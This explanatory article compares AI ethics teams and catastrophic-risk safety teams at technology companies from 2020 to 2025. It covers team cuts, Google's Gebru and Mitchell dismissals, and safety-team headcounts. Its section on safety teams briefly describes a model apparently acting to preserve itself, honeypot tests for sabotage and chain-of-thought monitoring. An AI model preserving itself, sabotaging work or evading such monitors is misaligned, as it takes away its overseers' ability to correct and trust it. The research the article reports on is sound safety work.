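# AI ethics teams and catastrophic-risk safety teams at technology companies, 2020 to 2025: why their standing differed

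## What were AI ethics teams and catastrophic-risk safety teams?

AI ethics teams and AI safety teams at technology companies work to keep the companies' AI systems from doing harm. An ethics team, often called a "responsible AI" team, works mainly on harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. A safety team works mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the chance that a future system helps someone kill a great many people, or escapes human control altogether.

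Between 2020 and early 2024, Google, Twitter, Meta and Microsoft cut or broke up ethics teams. Over much of the same period, three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, built up safety teams, though from 2024 some of those teams lost their leaders or broke up. Comparing ethics and safety teams takes some care because a team's name doesn't reliably show what its staff work on.

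### What ethics teams did

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who did AI ethics work at eight technology companies. The job included measuring the harms of a product, advising product teams on fixes, running internal audits, and red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures. It also involved a good deal of searching for work to do. One interviewee's team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, and had to find products to work on.

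A fairness audit checks whether a system produces systematically worse outcomes for some groups than for others. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The auditor takes past applicants who repaid their loans, splits them by sex, and works out what share of each group the model would have turned down. If it would have turned down 5 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women, the auditor looks for the cause in the training data, the model or the way the bank uses it. In practice, auditors often have no record of who belongs to which group. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed used language, region or zip code as stand-ins. A team at one social media company instead devised a measure of how unequal individual users' experiences were.

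Part of AI ethics work is documenting models. A model card, for example, is a short sheet that records what a model is for, what data went into it and how well it works for different groups. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of ethics work in companies. In the studies from before 2023, such records were frequently missing, and developers sometimes discovered bias by accident. Later studies describe dedicated staff, regular fairness tests and, for some employees, performance targets for documentation. Two thirds of the studies used interviews, so the improvement is largely self-reported. Even so, the studies suggest that ethics work did not simply decline, because it was becoming routine in the same years that several large companies were breaking up the teams that specialised in it.

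Product review means checking a planned product against the company's published principles. At Google, this was the job of the Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded in 2018. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, and worked with product teams to apply the AI Principles, which Gennai had helped write in 2017.

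Some teams also ran design workshops. Microsoft's Ethics & Society team had roughly 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and others at its peak in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. It invented Judgment Call, a card game for people who build products. *Judgment Call The Game* describes how players pick a real or fictional product and list everyone with a stake in it, including people it affects indirectly or leaves out. They then draw cards that assign a stakeholder, a rating and one of Microsoft's ethical principles, and each player writes a review of the product as that stakeholder. For example, a player might have to write a one-star review about fairness as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool.

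In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the head of the team presented the game as a safe way to start conversations that colleagues would otherwise avoid, and warned that it did not replace proper user research. The team published two other exercises alongside the game. In Harms Modeling, designers list what could go wrong and assess each harm by measures such as severity, scale, probability and frequency, much as security engineers do with possible attacks. In a Community Jury, a product's makers take questions from people it will affect for at least an hour and a half, with a neutral moderator.

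### What safety teams did

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It began as alignment research and became a standard product technique.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's new Superalignment team, argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods would fail on systems much smarter than people, because people could no longer supervise them reliably. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, then run it at very large scale. To do this, the team had to find ways for AI to help people grade work too hard for them to grade alone. It also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to train misaligned models deliberately to see whether its tests would catch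 them.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind team that spends much of its effort on monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers had doubts about reading it because it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that the mismatch occurs mostly on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without the reasoning. On a hard task the model needs the written steps to succeed, so a monitor that reads them has a real chance of spotting a harmful plan.

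Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Anthropic says the purpose is to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also investigate suspicious behaviour after it occurs. In one case, a model seemed to be acting to preserve itself, and they traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

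Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do in the hands of someone who wanted the worst from it. In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team for this, Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry. It was to track four areas:

- persuasion aimed at individuals
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help

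A model may be able to do something dangerous but never try, so safety teams also test how likely it is to try. Shah and Farquhar mention "honeypots", realistic situations in which researchers give a model an opportunity to commit sabotage and watch whether it does.

### Where they came from

Ethics teams grew out of academic research on algorithmic fairness, which expanded in the mid-2010s. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) links that expansion to the visible, documented harms that appeared once companies put AI systems into use. Public anger also contributed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes the "techlash" that followed the spread of disinformation online and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Congress summoned executives to testify.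 Companies published principles and hired experts to work on fairness and transparency in-house. Deng and colleagues date the start of active work at most of these companies to 2018. Critics soon spoke of ethics-washing, meaning ethics work that serves mainly to improve a company's image.

Safety teams grew out of writing about existential risk. Bo and colleagues trace the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky's work from 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), both about machines that surpass human intelligence and pursue their own goals. The research community that formed around these ideas developed largely separately from the one around fairness, but it also reached companies early. Google DeepMind dates its first safety team to 2016, two years before Google's Responsible Innovation team.

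### Where the line blurs

The mathematician Olle Häggström treats the difference as one of emphasis. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he objects to the common shorthand of "near-term" and "long-term" issues. As late as 2021, forecasts tended to place AI powerful enough to threaten human control decades away, but by 2024 many placed it less than ten years away, so "long-term" no longer fits well.

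The companies themselves use the terms "ethics" and "safety" even more loosely. Google's Responsible Innovation team, which was clearly an ethics team, listed safety among its commitments. Microsoft's AI principles include "reliability and safety". The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did similar work under the names responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety, though most trust and safety staff do other work, such as policing content. In 2023, OpenAI used "safety" for everything from the faults of current chatbots to superintelligence, but left bias and disinformation to staff outside its Superalignment team.

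Some work belongs to both kinds of team. OpenAI's Preparedness team tracks persuasion as a danger, and roughly 70 percent of entrants raised it when OpenAI ran a public contest for overlooked risks. Their scenarios included political influence and online radicalisation, which an ethics team would also consider part of its work. Companies also mix the two. Anthropic has an Alignment team, a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests models for what they can do, and a Societal Impacts team that studies how AI affects people. The only workable rule is to classify a team by its main work, whatever its name.

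### Measuring a team's standing

A team's standing is its position in its company. It can be judged fairly well by the team's headcount, its budget and computing power, whom it reports to, its power to delay a product, and whether it survives.

Headcount is the easiest measure to find and to misread, since staff who leave a central team may carry on the same work elsewhere. For safety teams, the most important part of the budget is computing power ("compute"), because experiments on large models need a lot of it. OpenAI promised Superalignment 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got anything close to that. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote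 in early 2025 that compute wasn't holding up any of its projects, but this was in a recruitment post.

A team's reporting line shows how close it is to the company's decision-makers. Shane Legg, one of Google DeepMind's founders, was the executive sponsor of its safety team. Microsoft's Ethics & Society team was part of the company's AI organisation, and a corporate vice president there told the staff about the cuts.

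On paper, the two kinds of team seem to differ most in their power to delay a product. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 restricts the release or further development of a model based on its level of risk. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had no such authority and had to persuade product teams, usually by arguing that a change would satisfy regulators or improve quality.

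However, a company's formal commitments can differ from what it does or achieves, a gap that organisation theorists call "decoupling". Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a school whose principal adopts a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom, so teachers may carry on as before. Even if they follow the policy, the school can play down its measures of achievement, and then nobody learns whether the pupils are better off. A company can likewise have principles and a team to apply them without changing its products.

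Survival sounds like a yes-or-no matter, but news reports use "disbanded" for at least five different outcomes:

- The company lays the staff off, and the work stops unless someone else picks it up.
- The company transfers the staff. When it moves them into product or research groups so that the work continues without a team of its own, the usual word is embedding.
- The leader goes and the team remains. Even here accounts can conflict: according to Platformer, Google fired the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, whereas Google described the departure as a resignation.
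- The company renames the team, sometimes after a merger. Google DeepMind's present safety team grew out of two earlier ones, called Alignment and Scalable Alignment.
- The company moves the team to another division, with the same people and task but a new boss, whose priorities may be different.

A team can lose most of its members to transfers and the rest to layoffs. In October 2022 Microsoft transferred most of its Ethics & Society team to other parts of the company. A vice president assured the remaining members, about seven people, that the team was "evolving", but Microsoft laid them off the following March. A headline saying that the company had eliminated its ethics team would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that some 30 people had lost their jobs, when most had been transferred.

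### Timeline

| Date | Kind of team | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Ethics | Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, leaves the company |
| February 2021 | Ethics | Google fires Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader |
| 2021 | Safety | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| September 2022 | Ethics | Meta breaks up its Responsible Innovation team |
| October 2022 | Ethics | Microsoft transfers most of its Ethics & Society team |
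| November 2022 | Ethics | Twitter lays off most of its machine-learning ethics team |
| March 2023 | Ethics | Microsoft lays off the rest of Ethics & Society |
| July 2023 | Safety | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team |
| October 2023 | Safety | OpenAI announces the Preparedness team |
| November 2023 | Ethics | Meta splits up its Responsible AI team |
| December 2023 | Safety | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
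| January 2024 | Ethics | News breaks that Google is splitting up its Responsible Innovation team |
| May 2024 | Safety | Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI, which dissolves Superalignment |
| October 2024 | Safety | OpenAI breaks up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for advanced AI |

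## What happened to the ethics teams from 2020 to early 2024?

Between December 2020 and January 2024, seven ethics teams lost their leaders, their members or their independence. Two were at Google, two at Meta, and one each at Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon's live-streaming service, Twitch. These events had little in common, though news reports often grouped them together as cuts to AI ethics. Twitter dismissed almost a whole team at once, while Google parted with a team's two leaders and then promised to double the team's staff.

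### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, a research group separate from the Responsible Innovation team that reviewed the company's products. Gebru had co-written a well-known study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), other researchers envied the team for producing work that challenged mainstream AI.

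In late 2020 Gebru, several Google colleagues, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, submitted a paper to a conference. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether large language models had become too big. These models learn to predict text from a vast quantity of writing, most of it from the internet.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first raised the environmental harm of training large language models. It cited an estimate that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. An ordinary training run used far less energy, which for Google's BERT model was about as much as a flight across the United States. The paper's greater concern was that floods and rising seas threaten people in Sudan and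 the Maldives, yet nobody was building comparable models for Sudanese Arabic or Dhivehi, the languages spoken there.

They also argued that a larger collection of text is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI gathered the training data for its GPT-2 model by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger collection to keep the pages most like those. Filtering out bad language can also make a dataset less representative. The makers of another dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which probably removed some of the text from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves.

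Tests on the finished model would also miss some problems. An auditor has to know in advance which groups to check, and software that scores text for toxicity can rate sentences as more toxic merely because they mention a marginalised group. Bender and colleagues proposed budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as could be documented within that budget.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a language model joins up sequences of words according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to what they mean. The paper called such a model a "stochastic parrot", stochastic meaning random. People read intention into fluent text whether or not there is any, so they may trust it too much. In 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".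 Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with invented sympathisers, so that a potential recruit would feel surrounded by like-minded people. Bender and colleagues also believed that GPT-3 and its contemporaries could pass tests of understanding without understanding anything, which would mean that much research effort was misdirected.

Most of the paper surveyed already published findings, and some of the advice was procedural, such as holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. But Bender and colleagues also urged the field to look beyond ever larger models. Those models were central to Google's research, and one of them, BERT, already helped to run its search engine.

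Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper didn't meet the company's bar for publication. He said it left out recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review before submitting it. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review, which obtained a copy from Bender, found that it mentioned some of this work but argued that such efforts had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The objection about missing research therefore looks weak, but the one about timing is harder to judge from outside.

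Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru and Google agree that the break followed Google's request to withdraw the paper. Gebru asked Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, for an explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), Gebru said she would plan to resign after a transition period if there was no more discussion. She also emailed an internal group for women researchers and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. Platformer published the email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

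The next day Google ended Gebru's employment by email. Dean told staff that she had set conditions for staying, and that the company accepted her "decision to resign" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Google AI ethics co-lead Timnit Gebru says she was fired*). Gebru said Google had fired her. She had wanted to agree on a last day after her holiday, but the company cut off her email account before she got back.

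Both accounts agree that Gebru threatened to leave and that Google ended her job sooner than she had proposed. Calling this a resignation is generous to Google, since she had offered a transition period and Google allowed none. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The paper came out in March 2021 under four names, one of them the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". According to its acknowledgements, seven people had written it, and some had removed their names on their employer's orders.

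By then Mitchell had also left. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network, as Gebru announced on Twitter in a message reproduced in Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021). A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), it accused her of multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Both explanations could be true, since a search for evidence against an employer can easily break the employer's rules. Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit the day it fired Mitchell. It did not release the findings, but it tied executives'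 pay to diversity efforts.

### The promise to double

Google kept the team. On 18 February, the day before it fired Mitchell, it brought its responsible AI research groups together under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who had earlier worked on internet telephony. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the move as an attempt to restore calm after months of chaos. Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, but Croak reported to Dean, whose decisions had set off the dispute. In an interview, Croak said there was "a lot of dissension" in the field over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and that she wanted a more diplomatic conversation (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*).

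In May 2021 Croak announced that the group would double to 200 researchers over the coming years. According to Mickle (2021), in *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, chief executive Sundar Pichai had also promised a larger operating budget. Croak did not give a timetable or a budget figure.

Critics doubted that hiring would solve the problem. Some staff had resigned, job candidates had turned down interviews, and a leading AI ethics conference had suspended Google's sponsorship. Samy Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who left Google after the dismissals, had just joined Apple. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and helped organise a 2018 staff walkout at Google, suspected ethics-washing. She said in Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* that Google wanted researchers who would take the title without asking awkward questions. Dylan Baker, an engineer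 working on ethical AI at Google, called the extra positions "posturing" as long as executives could block or fire people they found threatening.

A year later, Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team until February 2022, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna had left to join a research institute that Gebru founded, so she was not a neutral source. Croak replied that the company was still growing its responsible AI teams and increasing its investment. Google could have settled the question by saying how many people it had hired, but it declined to.

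Google said in May 2021 that it had merged 10 teams under Croak, but Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, later put the number at five or six. Doshi thought the merger had given the researchers a clearer common mission and more visibility among senior managers, and had allowed them to build tools to produce model cards more automatically across the company.

Other employees said the group had little influence over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division, told Tech Brew that no team outside the research organisation had to accept an ethics review. Reviewers had to persuade product teams that ethics would make the product better, and teams they did not persuade carried on. YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions. They heard from customers when something went wrong, and they asked for reviews. Lemoine still believed Google was heading in the right direction. Hanna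 was less hopeful, and found approval for publishing research arduous and arbitrary because the result depended heavily on the reviewer. Google declined to say whether it had changed the process.

Google therefore kept the team, gave it a more senior head and may have enlarged it, but the team lost much of the independence it had been known for. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Google had also cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs. According to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), Google called the report inaccurate and said it was continuing to invest in these teams.

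### Meta's two teams

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at what was then Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Its roughly two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others worked with outside privacy experts, users and academics to find possible harms in new products and in changes to existing ones. In 2021 Stewart published a blog post explaining why she was optimistic about the team. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022.

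*Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) linked the decision to the company's first fall in revenue since it went public and to a share price that had more than halved since January. Meta said that it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of the members, but it did not guarantee everyone a new job. In March 2023 it told Bove that most of them were still at the company and working directly with product teams, but it did not say how many had left.

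Meta took apart its Responsible AI team, a separate group, more gradually. In 2022 it decentralised the team and moved its staff closer to the product groups. In March 2023 the team's director, Esteban Arcaute, said responsible AI was still a priority. That November Meta split up the remaining team. Most members went to the generative AI team, which Meta had formed in February to build products that produce text and images, and the rest went to the division that maintains its AI infrastructure.

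A spokesperson said the change would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs", according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). The former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Most of them now belonged to the organisation whose products they were supposed to check. That might help them learn of problems earlier, but it also made it harder to press an objection their managers did not want to hear.

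### Twitter and Twitch

In 2021 Twitter created a team called Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, led by Rumman Chowdhury, to audit the company's algorithms for bias and other unintended harm. Its recruits included several people who had openly criticised large technology companies. The team found evidence of racial bias in Twitter's automatic picture-cropping software, which the company then stopped using. It also ran the first competition that rewarded outsiders for finding bias in an algorithm.

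Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter at the end of October 2022. About a week later, Twitter dismissed its ethics team as it began to lay off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. Kristian Lum, a member of the team, wrote that Twitter had let go of everyone "minus one", and Gizmodo (2022) found posts from around half a dozen people who had lost their jobs. Twitter did not explain why it cut this team in particular. In its email to staff, it said only that it wanted to put the company "on a healthy path". Twitter disbanded its human rights team at the same time.

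Bove reports that the team's members knew Musk intended to eliminate the team and spent the weeks before the takeover rushing to publish months of research. Twitter dismissed them rather than moving them to other departments, and it announced no plan to continue their work. Of the seven cases, this one is closest to what most readers would understand by "cutting an ethics team".

The Twitch case is similar but less clear. In March 2023 Amazon announced 9,000 job cuts, including about 400 at Twitch, or some 15 percent of Twitch's workforce. Liao's *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls* lists Responsible AI among the departments affected, along with marketing, customer support and others. Dan Clancy, Twitch's new chief executive, said that user and revenue growth had fallen short of expectations. He also blamed the wider economy in a company statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Twitch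 lays off more than 400 employees*.

Reports differ on how much of Twitch's AI ethics team was laid off. Duffy reported for CNN, in *It’s an especially bad time*, that Twitch laid off "some" employees who worked on responsible AI. Former employees told reporters that the company had closed a newly formed AI ethics team altogether. They also estimated, in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023), that Twitch had cut about 15 percent of the staff who watched for abusive or illegal behaviour. If they were right on both points, Twitch cut about the same share of its moderators as of its other staff, and a much larger share of its AI ethics staff. Such a new team would also have had little time to prove its value.

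### Microsoft's Ethics & Society team

Microsoft's team shrank in two steps, from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven in October 2022 and none in March 2023. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the first cut to the staff.

Montgomery said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones that would follow, to customers as fast as possible. He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, arguing that Microsoft's products had already done significant harm to society. Montgomery declined, saying that the pressures would remain the same and that the staff could not see everything he could.

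His remarks are the most direct evidence in any of the seven cases that a company reduced an ethics team because it was in a hurry to ship AI products, even though he said the team was only "evolving". He was an executive telling staff the reason at the time, apparently without expecting anyone outside to hear it.

The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them in an online meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. The company thanked them for "trailblazing work" and said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles.

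Microsoft also said the team had fewer than ten members, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. That was true in March 2023, but it leaves out that the team had been larger before the transfers.

In its last year the team had worked mainly on the risks of adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft products. One such product was Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to generate pictures from written descriptions. Testers found that an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that this could harm artists' livelihoods.

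Much of the memo's argument was commercial. The team wrote that complaints from artists and the resulting bad publicity would damage Microsoft's brand, and that the risk was serious enough to deal with beforehand. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the pictures they generated. The team thought it was ethically suspect to tell users they owned a picture if it closely reproduced somebody else's work.

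As its main safeguards, the team proposed blocking the names of living artists from prompts and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for that artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft released the tool in a handful of test countries without adopting either. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft rejected these two proposals but made other changes. Nothing required it to adopt the remedies its own specialists recommended.

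The team had written in its memo that few artists were likely to have agreed to the use of their work as training data. The picture agency Getty Images soon sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million of its photographs without permission. It filed the suit in February 2023, a month before Microsoft dismissed the team's last members.

### Google's Responsible Innovation team

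Google's product reviewers faced less upheaval than its researchers, and their work grew for several years. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported that the company had expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. The following year the number of reviews more than doubled, to over 500, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Most of the reviews concerned plans to put generative AI models into products and features.

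When reviewers considered lifelike generated pictures of people, they weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses that needed cheap images. Google decided to release the technology with strict testing and filters. In the same update, the company said it was folding its AI reviews into its general system for managing risk, and that some product divisions had developed their own review processes. The central team was already becoming one part of a larger bureaucracy before Google split it up.

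In January 2024 Jen Gennai, who had founded and led Google's responsible AI innovation team, left it suddenly. Google moved about 90 percent of the members to trust and safety, a group within its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees doubted that Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. The other 10 percent stayed where they were, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Sara Tangdall, another influential member, also left that month.

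The reviews continued. In a job advertisement that was online in April 2024, Google described a Responsible Innovation team inside trust and safety that checked projects against the AI Principles. The team had kept its name, its task and most of its people, but it had a new leader and was now part of a department that Google described in the same advertisement as fighting fraud and abuse. It is unknown whether the team's reviews carried less weight there. The split came at an awkward time, just after the workload had doubled.

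### Dismissals and transfers

| Team | Date | Size beforehand | Dismissed | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | December 2020 to February 2021 | No separate figure; about 100 in the merged group | Mitchell, and Gebru by her own account | The team, into Croak's organisation |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | No figure; Meta did not guarantee everyone a job | Most |
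| Microsoft, Ethics & Society | October 2022 and March 2023 | About 30 in 2020 | About seven | Most |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | No figure | All but one | None reported |
| Twitch, Responsible AI | March 2023 | No figure | Some or all; reports differ | None reported |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | No figure | None reported | All, mostly to generative AI |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | No figure | None reported | About 90 percent |

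Meta's Responsible Innovation team and Microsoft's Ethics & Society team had about 54 people in total, by the sizes given here. Their companies transferred most of them, as Google did with its own Responsible Innovation team. Far fewer people were dismissed. Information Age, summarising the Financial Times, reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter had together cut dozens of ethics jobs by March 2023, out of tens of thousands of layoffs.

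A transfer could still end part of the work. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and principles, survived the closure of Ethics & Society. But a former member of the closed team told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team's job had been to show them how. Microsoft responded that it had built this work into its engineering teams, and that "hundreds" of employees across the company worked on AI ethics, including the office's staff.

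Google also continued its yearly reporting, publishing a Responsible AI Progress Report in 2026. Specialists looking for work outside these companies had less reason for optimism. Lisa Talia Moretti, an academic in Britain who had advised businesses on adopting AI, says in The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) that one October she found jobs in her field had dropped sharply.

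## Did the safety teams grow while the ethics teams were being cut?

Safety teams grew while companies were cutting ethics teams, but they started very small. In 2023 Microsoft reported having more people working full-time on ethics than any company is known to have had on its safety team. The counts are incomplete, and most come from the companies themselves.

### Mandates and resources

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic in early 2021, a few weeks after Google ended Timnit Gebru's employment. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction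 after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It planned to spend the money on computing-intensive research aimed at making large models steerable, interpretable and robust. In its next round it raised $580 million for what it described as infrastructure for studying the safety of such models at large scale.

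It is hard to say how much of this counts as growth in safety staff. Anthropic's founding group came from OpenAI, where some of them already worked on safety, so at first the split moved safety researchers between companies without adding any. Anthropic also wasn't solely a safety team. Its launch statement listed the group's earlier work on GPT-3 alongside its safety research, and Dario Amodei said the goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them.

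In July 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's first members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team and other teams. OpenAI also invited outside machine-learning researchers to apply, but it did not say how many it would hire.

OpenAI was more specific about computing power, but its promise was narrower than it sounded. The 20 percent covered only compute secured by June 2023, a cut-off that OpenAI gave in a later statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. If the company's total compute then tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" on that problem but expected many teams to contribute, so it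 could have kept the promise in full and still given the Superalignment team much less than 20 percent. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not keep the promise.

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI announced that October, had a broader mandate and no published budget. It was to test models ranging from those OpenAI would build in the near future to those that might match people across most tasks. It also had to write a policy on what the company would do at each level of danger and who would oversee the decisions. The only resources in the announcement were prizes for the public contest about overlooked risks, in which up to ten entries would each win $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. The winning ideas included tampering with patients' doses of medicine and crashing planes by interfering with their radio communications.

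Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, planned to hire national security experts as well as AI researchers for his team at OpenAI, and had begun talks with the agency that oversees America's nuclear weapons. IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI* places the team between Superalignment and Safety Systems, a group that dealt with existing problems such as racist bias.

### Counting the safety staff

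In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported that their teams had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, a 1.9-fold rise in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37). When a reader asked for a headcount, one of the researchers replied that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on whom one included. That range implies roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

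The teams had therefore gained between 14 and 24 people, fewer than Microsoft's Ethics & Society team had at its peak. The growth rates depend on one way of drawing the boundary, which the researcher called arbitrary, though they expected other boundaries to give similar results. All of these figures exclude colleagues who worked on the safety of current products or on making models harder to attack.

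A total for OpenAI emerged much later, during the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). His count included the Preparedness and alignment teams, as well as the people who build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations. Some of these people would count as ethics or product staff at another company. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees by 2025, so even under this broad definition, safety staff made up less than 7 percent of the company.

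An independent estimate of the whole field, including universities and non-profit organisations, puts the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, up from about 100.

The estimate's author listed the known organisations, 67 of them active in technical safety in 2025. They checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what they called an intuitive guess at how many people worked there full time. The curve they fitted to the data rises by 21 percent a year, but doubling in three years requires 26 percent, so the curve does not quite match the two totals.

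The first rate overstates growth and the second understates it. The 2025 list included organisations missing from the 2022 one, so part of the apparent doubling comes from better counting. The fitted curve makes later growth look slower than it was because it uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since it opened, which inflates the early years. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having about 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was founded.

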